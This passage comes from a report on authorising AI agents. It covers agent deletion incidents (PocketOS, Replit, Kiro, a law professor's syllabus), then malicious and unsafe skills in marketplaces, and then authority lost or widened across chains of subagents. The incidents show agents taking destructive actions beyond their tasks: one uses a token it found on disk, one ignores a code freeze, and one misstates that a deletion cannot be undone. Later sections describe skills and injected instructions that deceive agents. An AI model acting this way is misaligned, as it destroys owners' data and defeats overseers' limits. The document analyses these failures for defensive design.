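5. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The volume held production data, and Railway's system deleted it immediately.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. As Abdelwahab explains, Railway's software treated the request like any other with a valid token. It would have treated a request from a deployment script the same way. Crane had meant the token for domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The check failed in much the same way as in Hardy's confused deputy, although the case isn't an exact match because no outsider tricked the agent. Railway's software confirmed that the token could delete the volume but had no information about what the token was for.

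When Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and might well produce a similar apology for a different mistake. The rule the agent quoted was about destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and didn't mention databases. Crane's broader argument is that enforcement belongs in the token system and the software that carries out deletions, not in a prompt, and this doesn't depend on the confession.

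Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane claims every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, such as staging, though he concedes the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because these narrower tokens restrict where an agent can act, but Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, a production-only token might still have been able to delete the production database.

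They also give different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote his post about a day after the deletion, when he believed that Railway had kept the backups in the same volume and that his newest usable copy was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

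On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The permanent loss Crane first described didn't happen, but his customers still had days of disruption. PocketOS had to wait for Railway to restore the data and didn't know for more than 30 hours whether it could.

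Several companies could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway has since added that delay to the API. Cursor, according to Crane, advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but they didn't stop this one. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

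### Three other incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. @IT reports that he repeated the instruction eleven times, but the agent still wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records. The agent then told him that he couldn't undo the deletion, but according to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation and did not change the agent's access to the database.

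An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 led to a public argument about whether to blame the agent or its permissions. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. A retelling in Cord Cutters News, *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, adds that Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, which were wider than intended, so the deletion didn't trigger the usual sign-off by several people.

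Amazon blames the outage on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon also disputes the report of a second incident. A spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company, not at AWS.

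The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and if the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent chose to delete. Amazon's defence that excessive access caused the outage supports the case for limiting what agents can reach. One of Amazon's remedies was mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back to a message that the agent had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes. The case involved no special credential. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies of files online. Unlike Replit's agent,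 Claude reported the damage plainly and suggested a way to repair it.

News reports can't show how often agents delete data. In all three cases of data loss, including PocketOS, the owner recovered the data from a copy the agent hadn't destroyed.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

People usually keep a backup in another building to protect it from fire, but this doesn't protect it from an agent whose token can delete both the database and the backup. The backup also needs to be behind a different credential.

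Baude's recovery may have depended partly on luck. Claude had offered to try again through the browser, which suggests it may have been able to reach his Dropbox account too. An agent that can restore old versions of files may also be able to delete them permanently.

A delay before deletion helps in a similar way, provided the agent can't cancel the delay and someone notices in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday. Crane noticed almost immediately, but a company whose agent works unattended all weekend might not notice before the delay ends.

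Crane also wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by email or text message. The message would have to go to an inbox or phone that the agent can't read. Requiring the volume's name to be typed into a box isn't enough, because an agent can type it as easily as a person can.

Backups are much less useful when the harm is outside the database. A company can restore its supplier records from last night's backup, but that won't recover a payment sent to a fraudster or unsend an email.

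### A credential for each task

The alternative to borrowed access is a credential that covers one task and expires soon afterwards. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The clerk starts the morning's run, and the framework asks an authorisation service for a token.
2. The service confirms that the clerk may pay invoices. It issues a token that names both her and the agent, allows payments of up to £5,000 to existing suppliers, and expires at noon.
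3. The framework keeps the token out of the prompt and out of any folder that the agent can read. The connector attaches it to each call.
4. A policy layer or the accounting system checks every call against those limits and refuses anything else, whatever the model outputs.
5. The accounting system records the clerk, the agent and the task alongside each payment.

Many accounting systems probably can't enforce limits this detailed, so a company may need to put a policy layer in front. That works only if the agent can't reach the accounting system another way. Railway, for example, deliberately leaves destructive actions out of its own MCP server, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. Abdelwahab adds that users of the online version log in through a browser and choose which projects an agent can reach, and that its tokens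 are short-lived and never stored on disk. He concludes that an agent can't "go rogue" there. That is true at most for an agent that can't get hold of another credential. The PocketOS agent found a token on disk and used it to call Railway's API directly.

Narrower access would probably have prevented each of the deletions, as well as the imaginary fraud:

| Case | What the agent was meant to do | Limit that would probably have stopped it |
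|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Fix a problem in staging | Credentials that work only in staging |
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | Read-only access to the production database |
| Kiro | Fix a minor bug, according to @IT | A role that cannot delete the production environment |
| Law professor | Check page numbers in old notes | Write access to a copy of those notes only |
| Fake bank details | Pay suppliers | A token that cannot edit supplier records |

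These limits are harder to set in advance than to identify after an incident. Someone has to work out what each job needs, and a token that expires too early will stop a run before it finishes. If refusals become a nuisance, staff may well issue a broader token to get the work done. Abdelwahab admits that, in the PocketOS case, Railway's easiest setup route produced a token with more access than the work required.

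A well-designed token also can't show whether a permitted action is sensible. The procurement agent, for example, accepted bad contract terms within its financial limit. Similarly, the invoice agent could pay the supplier £4,180 before noon and pass every check even if the chairs never arrived.

Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. A supplier could send ten false invoices for £4,900 each, all within the agent's limit per payment. A daily cap would help with payments, but it is harder to write a rule that stops an agent from leaking the customer list when it is allowed both to read the list and to send email. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

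Some tasks need dangerous permissions. If an engineer asks an agent to delete unused volumes, the agent's token has to allow deletion. The token can exclude volumes the engineer knows are in use, but it has to cover the ones the engineer is unsure about, because checking those is most of the agent's work.

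## Skill reuse without policy control

A skill shapes what an agent does within the limits set by its credentials. A company that installs a skill relies on its author's judgment about how to do a job. The company has often never met the author, and it usually has no record of which jobs the author had in mind.

### The life of a skill

A skill's main file opens with a few lines of metadata. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical example for reviewing code. The metadata lists the skill's name, description, trigger phrases (such as "review code") and required permissions. Numbered instructions follow, one of which runs a bundled script. The example has no entry for who reviewed the skill, which teams may use it, when its approval expires or how to withdraw it.

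| Step | Who decides | What usually goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The author, or an agent | The setting and limits the author had in mind |
| Published | The author, sometimes with a marketplace's approval | The name of any reviewer |
| Found | The user, from descriptions, download counts and scanner labels | The reason for the choice |
| Installed | The user or an administrator | Permitted uses and an expiry date |
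| Selected | The model | Why the skill seemed relevant |
| Loaded | The framework | Which version of the text entered the prompt |
| Run | The model and framework, within the agent's permissions | Which actions followed from the skill |
| Updated | Whoever now controls the source files | What changed, who has the old version and how to recall it |

A careful company can keep these records itself, but nothing in the process forces it to.

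Skill marketplaces can require very little from publishers. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and from GitHub, where most of the files are stored. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and SkillsDirectory require publishers to log in with a GitHub account. Skills.sh has no publisher login and lists a skill when someone downloads it with the site's command-line tool. By October 2026, skills.sh listed more than 963,000 skills, according to *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

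Because the model selects a skill by its name and description, a skill's author can widen its use by editing a single sentence. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that frameworks typically insert a selected skill's instructions as if they were a message from the user, which gives a stranger's text the same standing as the user's own request.

Any script in a skill runs with the agent's permissions and credentials. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what skills do. A user approves a skill once, based on its description, and the skill may then read files, download code and open network connections without another prompt. The size of the gap depends on the framework's permission mode.

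Skills.sh sends users to GitHub for the files, so whoever controls a skill's GitHub repository decides what the next user gets, and that control can pass to someone else. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an outsider could have taken over. Among the skills with download figures, the median was 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out.

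### Why a skill is not an ordinary software library

Programmers have reused strangers' code for decades, and they know about the risks of stolen accounts, abandoned projects and malicious packages. Reusing skills carries all of these risks and some that reusing libraries doesn't.

A skill's instructions are written in prose, so they are less predictable than a library function, which a programmer can test and expect to give the same result for the same input. For example, the effect of "refund the customer if the delay was unreasonable" depends on how the model interprets "unreasonable". Replacing the model could change who gets a refund, even if nobody has edited the skill.

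The model also determines when a skill is used. A programmer calls a library in a line of code that a colleague can review. An agent may start using a skill halfway through a task, with nobody watching, because a request resembles the skill's description.

Whether a skill is acceptable depends on where it runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MALSKILLS* that reading files, running commands and contacting a server are not malicious in themselves. A skill that deploys software may need to do all three, but the same actions may be alarming in one that formats documents. Similarly, a harmless skill may comply with company policy in one setting and violate it in another.

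### A refund skill in two teams

Suppose a retailer's electronics team writes a skill with the description "Handle refund requests from customers". The skill instructs the agent to check the order, refund up to £200 if the item arrived damaged, and ask a supervisor about anything larger. The team's real limit is £200, and the skill works well.

A second team handles goods that other firms sell through the retailer's website. It finds the skill in a shared folder and gives it to its own agent. This team's refund limit is £50, because the retailer has to recover each refund from the seller, and the seller wants a photograph of the damage first. A customer reports a broken £140 lamp. The request matches the skill's description, so the agent loads the skill and refunds £140 without asking for a photograph. The seller then refuses to reimburse the retailer.

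The skill gave the agent authority up to £200, but the team's policy set the limit at £50. A security scanner would have had nothing to flag, because there was no attacker, the skill contained no faulty code, and the agent followed its instructions. The author can truthfully say that she wrote the skill for her own team, and the manager who installed it can truthfully say that he took it for company procedure. If the skill's record had limited it to electronics orders, it would have been clear who had made the mistake.

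A better repair is to remove the refund limit from the skill and keep each team's limit in the company's policy layer. The skill would then explain how to handle a refund, and the policy layer would block the £140 payment regardless of the skill's instructions. Each team's limit would still apply if the electronics team later raised its own to £300 and every copy of the skill updated overnight. The policy layer would not catch the missing photograph unless the software could check for one.

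### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

Published figures for the share of bad skills run from 0.16% to 46.8%, largely because researchers count different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, perhaps by accident. A suspicious skill has set off a scanner, possibly in error. A malicious skill was built to do harm, and confirming that usually takes a close look at its code and behaviour.

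*Agent Skills in the Wild* reports at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. It defines vulnerability broadly, grouping malice, carelessness and risky patterns together because the researchers' scanner could not reliably separate them. A skill could count merely for requesting excessive permissions. In a smaller sample that the researchers sorted by purpose, 67.4% of security-testing skills counted as vulnerable, partly because such tools have to do things that look dangerous.

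Scanner error probably doesn't explain the high 26.1% figure. On hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the true share of vulnerable skills is about 27%. The same study found that a smaller share, 5.2%, had patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malicious intent.

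In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills for malicious ones. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 candidates, then ran each candidate in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something that warranted a closer look. Two researchers examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16% of the original collection. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

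Both studies drew on the same two marketplaces, about a month apart, so the gap between 26.1% and 0.16% comes mostly from their different definitions. The 0.16% figure is also a minimum, because the researchers never ran the other 94,093 skills, and a skill that did nothing harmful during a 60-second test could have passed.

Wang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and the security company Snyk, in its *Technical Report* (2026), have also confirmed malicious skills by manual review.

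| Study | Source of skills | Skills collected | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Two marketplaces | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |

Snyk, which sells security products, counted republished copies separately and didn't have time to review everything its scanner flagged. Wang and colleagues were still waiting for the marketplaces to confirm their 400. Even so, all four shares are below 2%, far from the figures that marketplaces display.

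### Why marketplace scanners disagree

Marketplaces scan the skills they list and show users the results. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, these scans mark 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The marketplaces use different scanners, so these figures aren't a reliable comparison of how dangerous their skills are.

To separate differences between scanners from differences between marketplaces, the researchers compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one. All five scanners flagged just 33. The list of suspicious skills a user gets would therefore depend heavily on which scanner they use.

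Many skills belong to a larger GitHub repository, whose documentation and code can explain why a skill needs, for example, to read a password. The researchers then used a language model to compare each skill with its repository in 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged. Only 15 of these cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

That 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills. It also excludes ClawHub, where the skills have no GitHub repository to examine. In the 15 cases, the repository itself looked suspicious, so the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a malicious skill in an ordinary-looking project. Two people checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign. The result is good evidence that most scanner alarms are false, but it doesn't establish how many malicious skills remain.

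### The ClawHub campaign

The worst known case was a campaign on ClawHub that security researchers call ClawHavoc. According to Zhao and colleagues, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 entries, or about 12%, and later reports put the total above 824 after the registry had passed 10,700 skills. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco estimate of more than 800, or roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage doesn't match the later count, since 824 out of 10,700 is less than 8%, but Cisco may have used an earlier count of the registry.

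The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and traced 81% of them to two accounts. Most belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency. Similarly, one actor was behind 54.1% of the 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Blocking a few publishers could remove most known malicious skills, but the same people could open new accounts.

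CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for European Union institutions, summarised a separate incident in June 2026. Ou and colleagues report that a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" deceived both developers and AI agents into running harmful installation steps. They list stolen passwords and data, malware and unauthorised remote access as consequences of such incidents. When an agent is deceived, there may be no person who decided to install anything.

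### Skills that agents write for themselves

Some agents save what they learn from a task as a new skill so that they don't have to work out the same procedure again. The skill may enter the library without a human writing or reviewing it. Suppose a supervisor lets the refund agent pay £350 to one long-standing customer. If the agent saves this as "refund long-standing customers up to £350", it has turned a single exception into a standing rule, and the supervisor may never find out.

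Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested whether harm can persist in this way. They ran 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of saving and revising skills through 25 sequences of tasks each. A sequence had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything except the skill library between tasks, so if an agent caused more harm in the new session than one with no saved skills, the extra harm had to come from the library.

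All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session. In one example, a user asks an agent to send local settings files to an outside address and to save this as the team's convention. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again. Saving skills also made the agents better at harmless work in 15 of the combinations, so a company that measured only usefulness could miss the danger.

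Half of the learning tasks were malicious by design, and all four agents ran on the same language model. The experiment shows that a bad instruction can outlast the conversation it came from, but not how often this happens when users are honest.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu et al., 2026) studied skill accumulation more directly, but it measured task success, not safety. The agent worked through five rounds of command-line tasks and saved new skills after each round. Its success rate peaked in the third round, and by the fifth it was only two percentage points above its starting level. With 50 tasks in the learning set and 25 in the final test, that difference is about one task at most.

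Removing the skills responsible for the decline recovered only 17% of the lost performance. The agent had written later skills with the faulty ones in its prompt, so the same mistakes had spread. A full clean-up would have to remove those later skills too, but existing libraries don't record which skills the agent was using when it wrote a new one.

Other evidence on performance is mixed. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents with self-written skills scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents without skills, though scores improved in one of the five setups. Self-written skills did better in settings such as games, where software can check whether a skill worked.

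These studies support testing a skill before an agent may rely on it. Shang and colleagues kept each new skill out of the prompt until it had passed a format check, a trial on separate tasks and a review by a language model. They then admitted only skills that improved results in combination with the others. The agent improved in every round and finished ten points above the best result without these checks. Mao and colleagues checked skills both when OpenClaw saved them and when it retrieved them, which cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. *Skill-V* (2026) proposes also retesting stored skills as new experience arrives. It is still unknown whether safety declines as skills accumulate in ordinary, honest use.

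### Controls over the whole life of a skill

A company can start with an approved registry, a collection of reviewed skills that its agents may load, and block all others. Each entry needs a record. For the refund skill, it might look like this:

| Entry | Refund skill |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of electronics support |
| Reviewer | A named person in finance, with the date |
| Permitted use | Electronics orders only |
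| Version | 1.4, with a digital fingerprint of the files |
| Permissions | Read orders and request refunds |
| Expiry | Six months after review |
| Recall | Who can withdraw it, and which agents have it |

The registry should hold its own fixed copy of each skill's files, as Holzbauer and colleagues recommend. They also recommend stronger checks on publishers' identities and clearer records of where a skill came from. With a fixed copy, a new owner of an abandoned repository could not have changed what users downloaded. The recommendations are based on experience with ordinary software packages, and the researchers did not test how much harm these measures would prevent among skills.

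A publisher can attach a cryptographic signature to a skill so that the framework can confirm that the files came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered them since. The signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest or that the skill suits its new user. Even if the electronics team signed its refund skill, the other team's agent would still refund £140.

With a pinned version, the agent keeps using the exact files that someone reviewed until someone approves a replacement. This also delays fixes. Pinning fails if a script in the skill downloads more code each time it runs, so reviewers have to look for such downloads and either forbid them or pin them as well.

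Declared permissions need software to enforce them, and they may be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues built a scanner that compares what a skill declares with what its code does, but they gave this comparison the least weight in the overall score because skill authors fill in the declarations inconsistently.

Re-review of a skill should cover changes to its prose as well as its code. Adding one zero raises a refund limit from £200 to £2000, and a malware scanner would not flag the change. Reviewers should check a new description just as carefully, since it can lead the model to apply the skill to requests that the original reviewer never considered.

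Recalling a skill is harder than removing it from a marketplace, which stops new downloads but doesn't necessarily delete existing copies. A company needs to know which agents have the skill, disable it on all of them, and check what they did with it. In the refund example, that check would mean finding every customer of the second team who received more than £50.

Human review takes time, but automated checks can be cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24 comparing 3,000 flagged cases with their repositories. A company could scan every skill and save human review for those that spend money, delete data or send information outside the company.

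### Prose that doesn't match behaviour

Even a thorough scan can't confirm that a skill does what its description says. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) identifies this gap in ClawHub's own scanning, which looks for known malicious code and obvious warning signs. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation skill with a mandatory "backup" step. The instructions look routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, but this one sent the user's presentation to a stranger's server.

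Chen and colleagues tested their scanner, which examines files without running them. It caught 93% of skills that sent data out, but only 42% of those that manipulated the agent through prose, and none of those that deleted the user's files. Malicious deletion uses the same commands as legitimate clean-up. The researchers wrote the malicious samples themselves, and the prose group had only 12 skills and the deletion group only 11.

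*MalSkillBench* found the same weakness with much more data, testing 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of the skills with malicious code, but did far worse when the attack was in the instructions. Software package scanners covered only the code, and prompt injection detectors covered only the instructions. Combining them didn't reveal whether a skill's code and instructions matched.

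Running a skill in a test environment helps, but a tester can't try every request a model might match to it. For the refund skill, the tester would also need to know each team's policy to recognise that a £140 refund was wrong.

### Skills that are safe only on their own

Reviewers usually check one skill at a time, but an agent may use several in one task. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) formalizes the problem. Let *Q* be everything that counts as safe, and let *G*(*s*) be all the ways of arranging the capabilities of a skill *s*. Two skills pass separate reviews if *G*(*s*₁) and *G*(*s*₂) both lie inside *Q*. But together they also allow a set of arrangements, *E*, that neither allows alone. If any part of *E* lies outside *Q*, the pair is unsafe, and reviewing each skill separately will not reveal this.

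The agent that leaks a customer list because it is allowed to both read the list and send email is one such case if the two abilities come from different skills. The theorem shows that such pairs can exist, but not that they are common.

Checking combinations in advance quickly becomes impractical. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) analysed 1,520 skills, of which 651 passed individual inspection. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs and about 45.8 million groups of three. Even checking every pair wouldn't be enough, because two skills may be unrelated in one task and connected in another. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) gives the example of a security-audit skill whose output makes a later installation seem justified.

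Ordinary skills can also cause this failure. Suppose the retailer adds a skill for sending replacements to customers whose goods arrive damaged. This skill and the refund skill each comply with policy, but an agent with both could refund the electronics customer's broken £140 speaker and also send a new one. Reviewing either skill again would not reveal a fault. The retailer could instead use its policy layer to cap the total compensation for each order, whichever skills the agent has loaded.

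## Delegation to subagents without a clear owner

A subagent works from what another agent passes to it, usually a short summary of part of the job, and may never receive the user's original instructions. If it does something the user had ruled out, the log can still show a valid request from an authorised agent.

### One request through three agents

Suppose the clerk writes to the invoice agent: "Pay this morning's invoices, but hold the office chairs until the supplier replaces the two broken ones. Ask me about anything over £5,000." The invoice agent acts as coordinator and starts a matching agent to compare the invoices with purchase orders. The matching agent then starts a payment agent.

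| Hop | Task summary | Context | Credential | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk to coordinator | The clerk's full message | The accounts mailbox | A token that can schedule payments | Nothing |
| Coordinator to matching agent | "Match these 30 invoices and get them paid. Hold the chairs." | The invoices and their orders | The same token | The reason for the hold, and the £5,000 limit |
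| Matching agent to payment agent | "Schedule these 30 payments." | Suppliers, amounts and bank details | The same token | The hold as well |

The hold disappears at the last handoff because, without the clerk's explanation, "hold the chairs" looks like a query about matching. The chair invoice matches its order exactly, so the matching agent treats the query as settled and puts the £4,180 on the payment list. A builder's invoice for £6,200 also goes through because neither of the later agents received the limit.

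Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. Each handoff between agents can compress, change or drop part of the context, so the final action can be authenticated but no longer match what the person authorised. As with a single agent, the accounting system checks the token but not the clerk's message.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions people carry out without thinking about them. A model's zone is wide, because it generally complies with anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or conflict with its standing instructions. In a long chain, each agent may therefore forward a slightly wrong request without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to query ambiguous requests or ask a person. That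 might have helped the matching agent, but the payment agent would have had nothing to query, because "Schedule these 30 payments" isn't ambiguous.

A company could instead attach the clerk's original message to every summary. This takes little effort and would probably have saved the chairs, but it also shares the rest of the message with agents that don't need it. The payment agent would get another chance to notice the hold, but nothing would stop it from paying if it missed the hold again.

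### Getting a result without the permission

A chain of agents can widen authority as well as lose instructions. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent, which has no permission to make payments, passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task is read-only. The subagent has a valid payment credential and makes the payment.

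An agent can get the same result by starting another agent. If a company gives its payment agents their own credential, any agent that can start a payment agent can, in effect, pay suppliers. Neither case requires an attacker, since an agent trying to finish its task may well use whichever other agent can do the next step.

Reviewing each agent's permissions separately won't reveal this. To find out what an agent can reach, the company has to combine that agent's permissions with those of every agent it can ask or start, directly or through other agents. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording which subagents each agent can create. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions an agent may grant to others.

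Asking someone with more access to act can be legitimate. Staff who can't use the company's bank account routinely ask accounts payable to pay bills. One tightly limited payment agent may also be safer than giving every agent a payment token. But the payment agent has to check the authority behind each request as well as its own, because otherwise anyone who can send it a message can make a payment.

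### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that each hop may pass on the same authority or less, never more. If *A*₀ is the set of actions that the person authorises for the task, and *A*ᵢ is the authority of the agent after hop *i*, the rule is:

*A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ for every hop

It follows that no agent in the chain can have a permission that was missing from *A*₀. Applied to the clerk's request, the permissions might look like this:

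| Holder | Read invoices and orders | Schedule payments | Edit supplier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's own account | Yes | Any amount | Yes |
| The clerk's grant for this task (*A*₀) | Yes | Up to £5,000 each, chairs excluded | No |
| Coordinator | Yes | Up to £5,000 each, chairs excluded | No |
| Matching agent | Yes | No | No |
| Payment agent | No | Up to £5,000 each, chairs excluded | No |

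A money limit fits the rule because payments of up to £1,000 are a subset of payments of up to £5,000. With the permissions in the table, the matching agent can no longer start the payment agent because it has no payment permission to pass on, so the coordinator has to start both.

With these limits, the accounting system would block the payment for the chairs even though the payment agent was never told to hold it. But someone first has to turn the clerk's sentence into a limit, and someone has to lift that limit when the replacements arrive. The payment agent still isn't told the clerk's purpose, which is to pay only for goods that arrived in good condition, so if a different supplier had also sent broken goods, that payment would go through.

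Attenuation also concentrates authority at the top of the chain. The coordinator needs every permission its subagents will need, so the agent that reads incoming email also has the broadest permissions. A company can avoid this by having an authorisation service issue the payment agent's permissions directly from the clerk's grant.

The subset rule also does not limit the agents' combined spending. Suppose the clerk sets a budget of £5,000 for the whole run, and the coordinator starts five payment agents, each with a token that allows it to spend £5,000. Each delegation obeys the rule, but together the agents can spend £25,000. Either the coordinator has to divide the budget between them, or the accounting system has to count their spending together.

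### Signed tokens and relationship checks

Software can enforce attenuation with a signed token that each holder can narrow but not widen. Tomašev and colleagues propose "delegation capability tokens" of this kind, based on existing designs such as macaroons, which date from 2014. In a macaroon, the issuing service computes a signature with a secret key. To add a restriction *c*, such as "read only", the holder combines it with the current signature *s*ₙ using a one-way function *H*:

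*s*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*s*ₙ, *c*)

The holder passes on the restrictions and the new signature, but not the old one. The next agent can add another restriction in the same way, but can't remove one because it can't work backwards to the earlier signature. The service that issued the token has the key, so it can recompute the sequence of signatures and check that the restrictions are intact.

The service also has to be able to interpret each restriction. An accounting system can easily apply "up to £5,000", but it can't apply "except the chairs" unless both sides have agreed on how to identify the invoice for the chairs.

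Relationship-based authorisation stores delegations in a live record rather than in the token. In Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an agent can open a document only if the software finds a person who may open it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent, and an active session for the agent in the right part of the organisation. A delegation can expire, apply only under certain conditions, or limit the number of further hops. A limit of zero prevents the agent from delegating at all.

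In the paper's main example, a developer, Alice, delegates to a planning agent, which delegates document reading to one subagent and code changes to another. If a document contains a hidden instruction to publish the company's code, the reading agent can't carry it out because it has no access to the code repository. But it could include the instruction in its summary, and the planning agent could then pass it to the coding agent as a task. The coding agent has a valid delegation for code changes, so the check may well allow the task.

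Ibrahim and Li prove that, if a company sets up the system correctly, no agent gets access without those three things. Their proof doesn't guarantee that authority narrows at each hop, and whoever writes the policy decides what counts as narrower.

Neither approach is ready for general use across long chains. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that, for a single hop, services can already issue a token that names the user and the agent separately. But as of April 2026 it found no production-ready standard that let every service along a longer chain trace an agent's authority back to a person. No widely deployed token format carried the whole chain verifiably, and services had no shared vocabulary for deciding whether one permission was narrower than another. The security section of one draft standard still contained only a "TODO" note. Surapani and colleagues describe the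 token schemes as early proposals from a small number of sources.

Relationship checks may be closer to practical use within a single company. Ibrahim and Li built theirs on OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system. In their largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. The mean check time was 2.2 times what it was without agents, so some checks were much slower. The data were synthetic, and the design assumes a central service that every agent must go through.

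Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having an independent identity, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A company can't trace a chain of delegation when every agent in it appears in the log under the same name.

### Stopping a task that has already spread

Suppose the clerk learns at ten past nine that someone has broken into a supplier's email account, and she cancels the payment run, but the coordinator has already started its subagents. Stopping the coordinator may not stop them, and removing the clerk's own right to make payments won't either if the accounting system checks only the token. The cancellation has to reach every running subagent, including any that other subagents have started.

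Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel every active token in the chain when, for example, monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. With macaroons, the company doesn't need a list of every narrowed copy, because all the copies come from one original and a service can block them together by rejecting the original's identifier. Cancellation works only if each service checks for it before acting. If a service checks only the signature, the copies work until they expire, so a token that lasts five minutes is much safer than one that lasts all day.

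A live record makes cancellation simpler. Ibrahim and Li prove that once the company deletes the delegation from the clerk to the coordinator, every agent further down the chain fails its next check, unless another valid chain leads to it. If a second clerk has delegated work to the same payment agent, for example, that agent still has access and could finish the first clerk's cancelled payments on the second clerk's authority. To prevent this, the company could start a separate payment agent for each task or have the accounting system check which task a payment belongs to.

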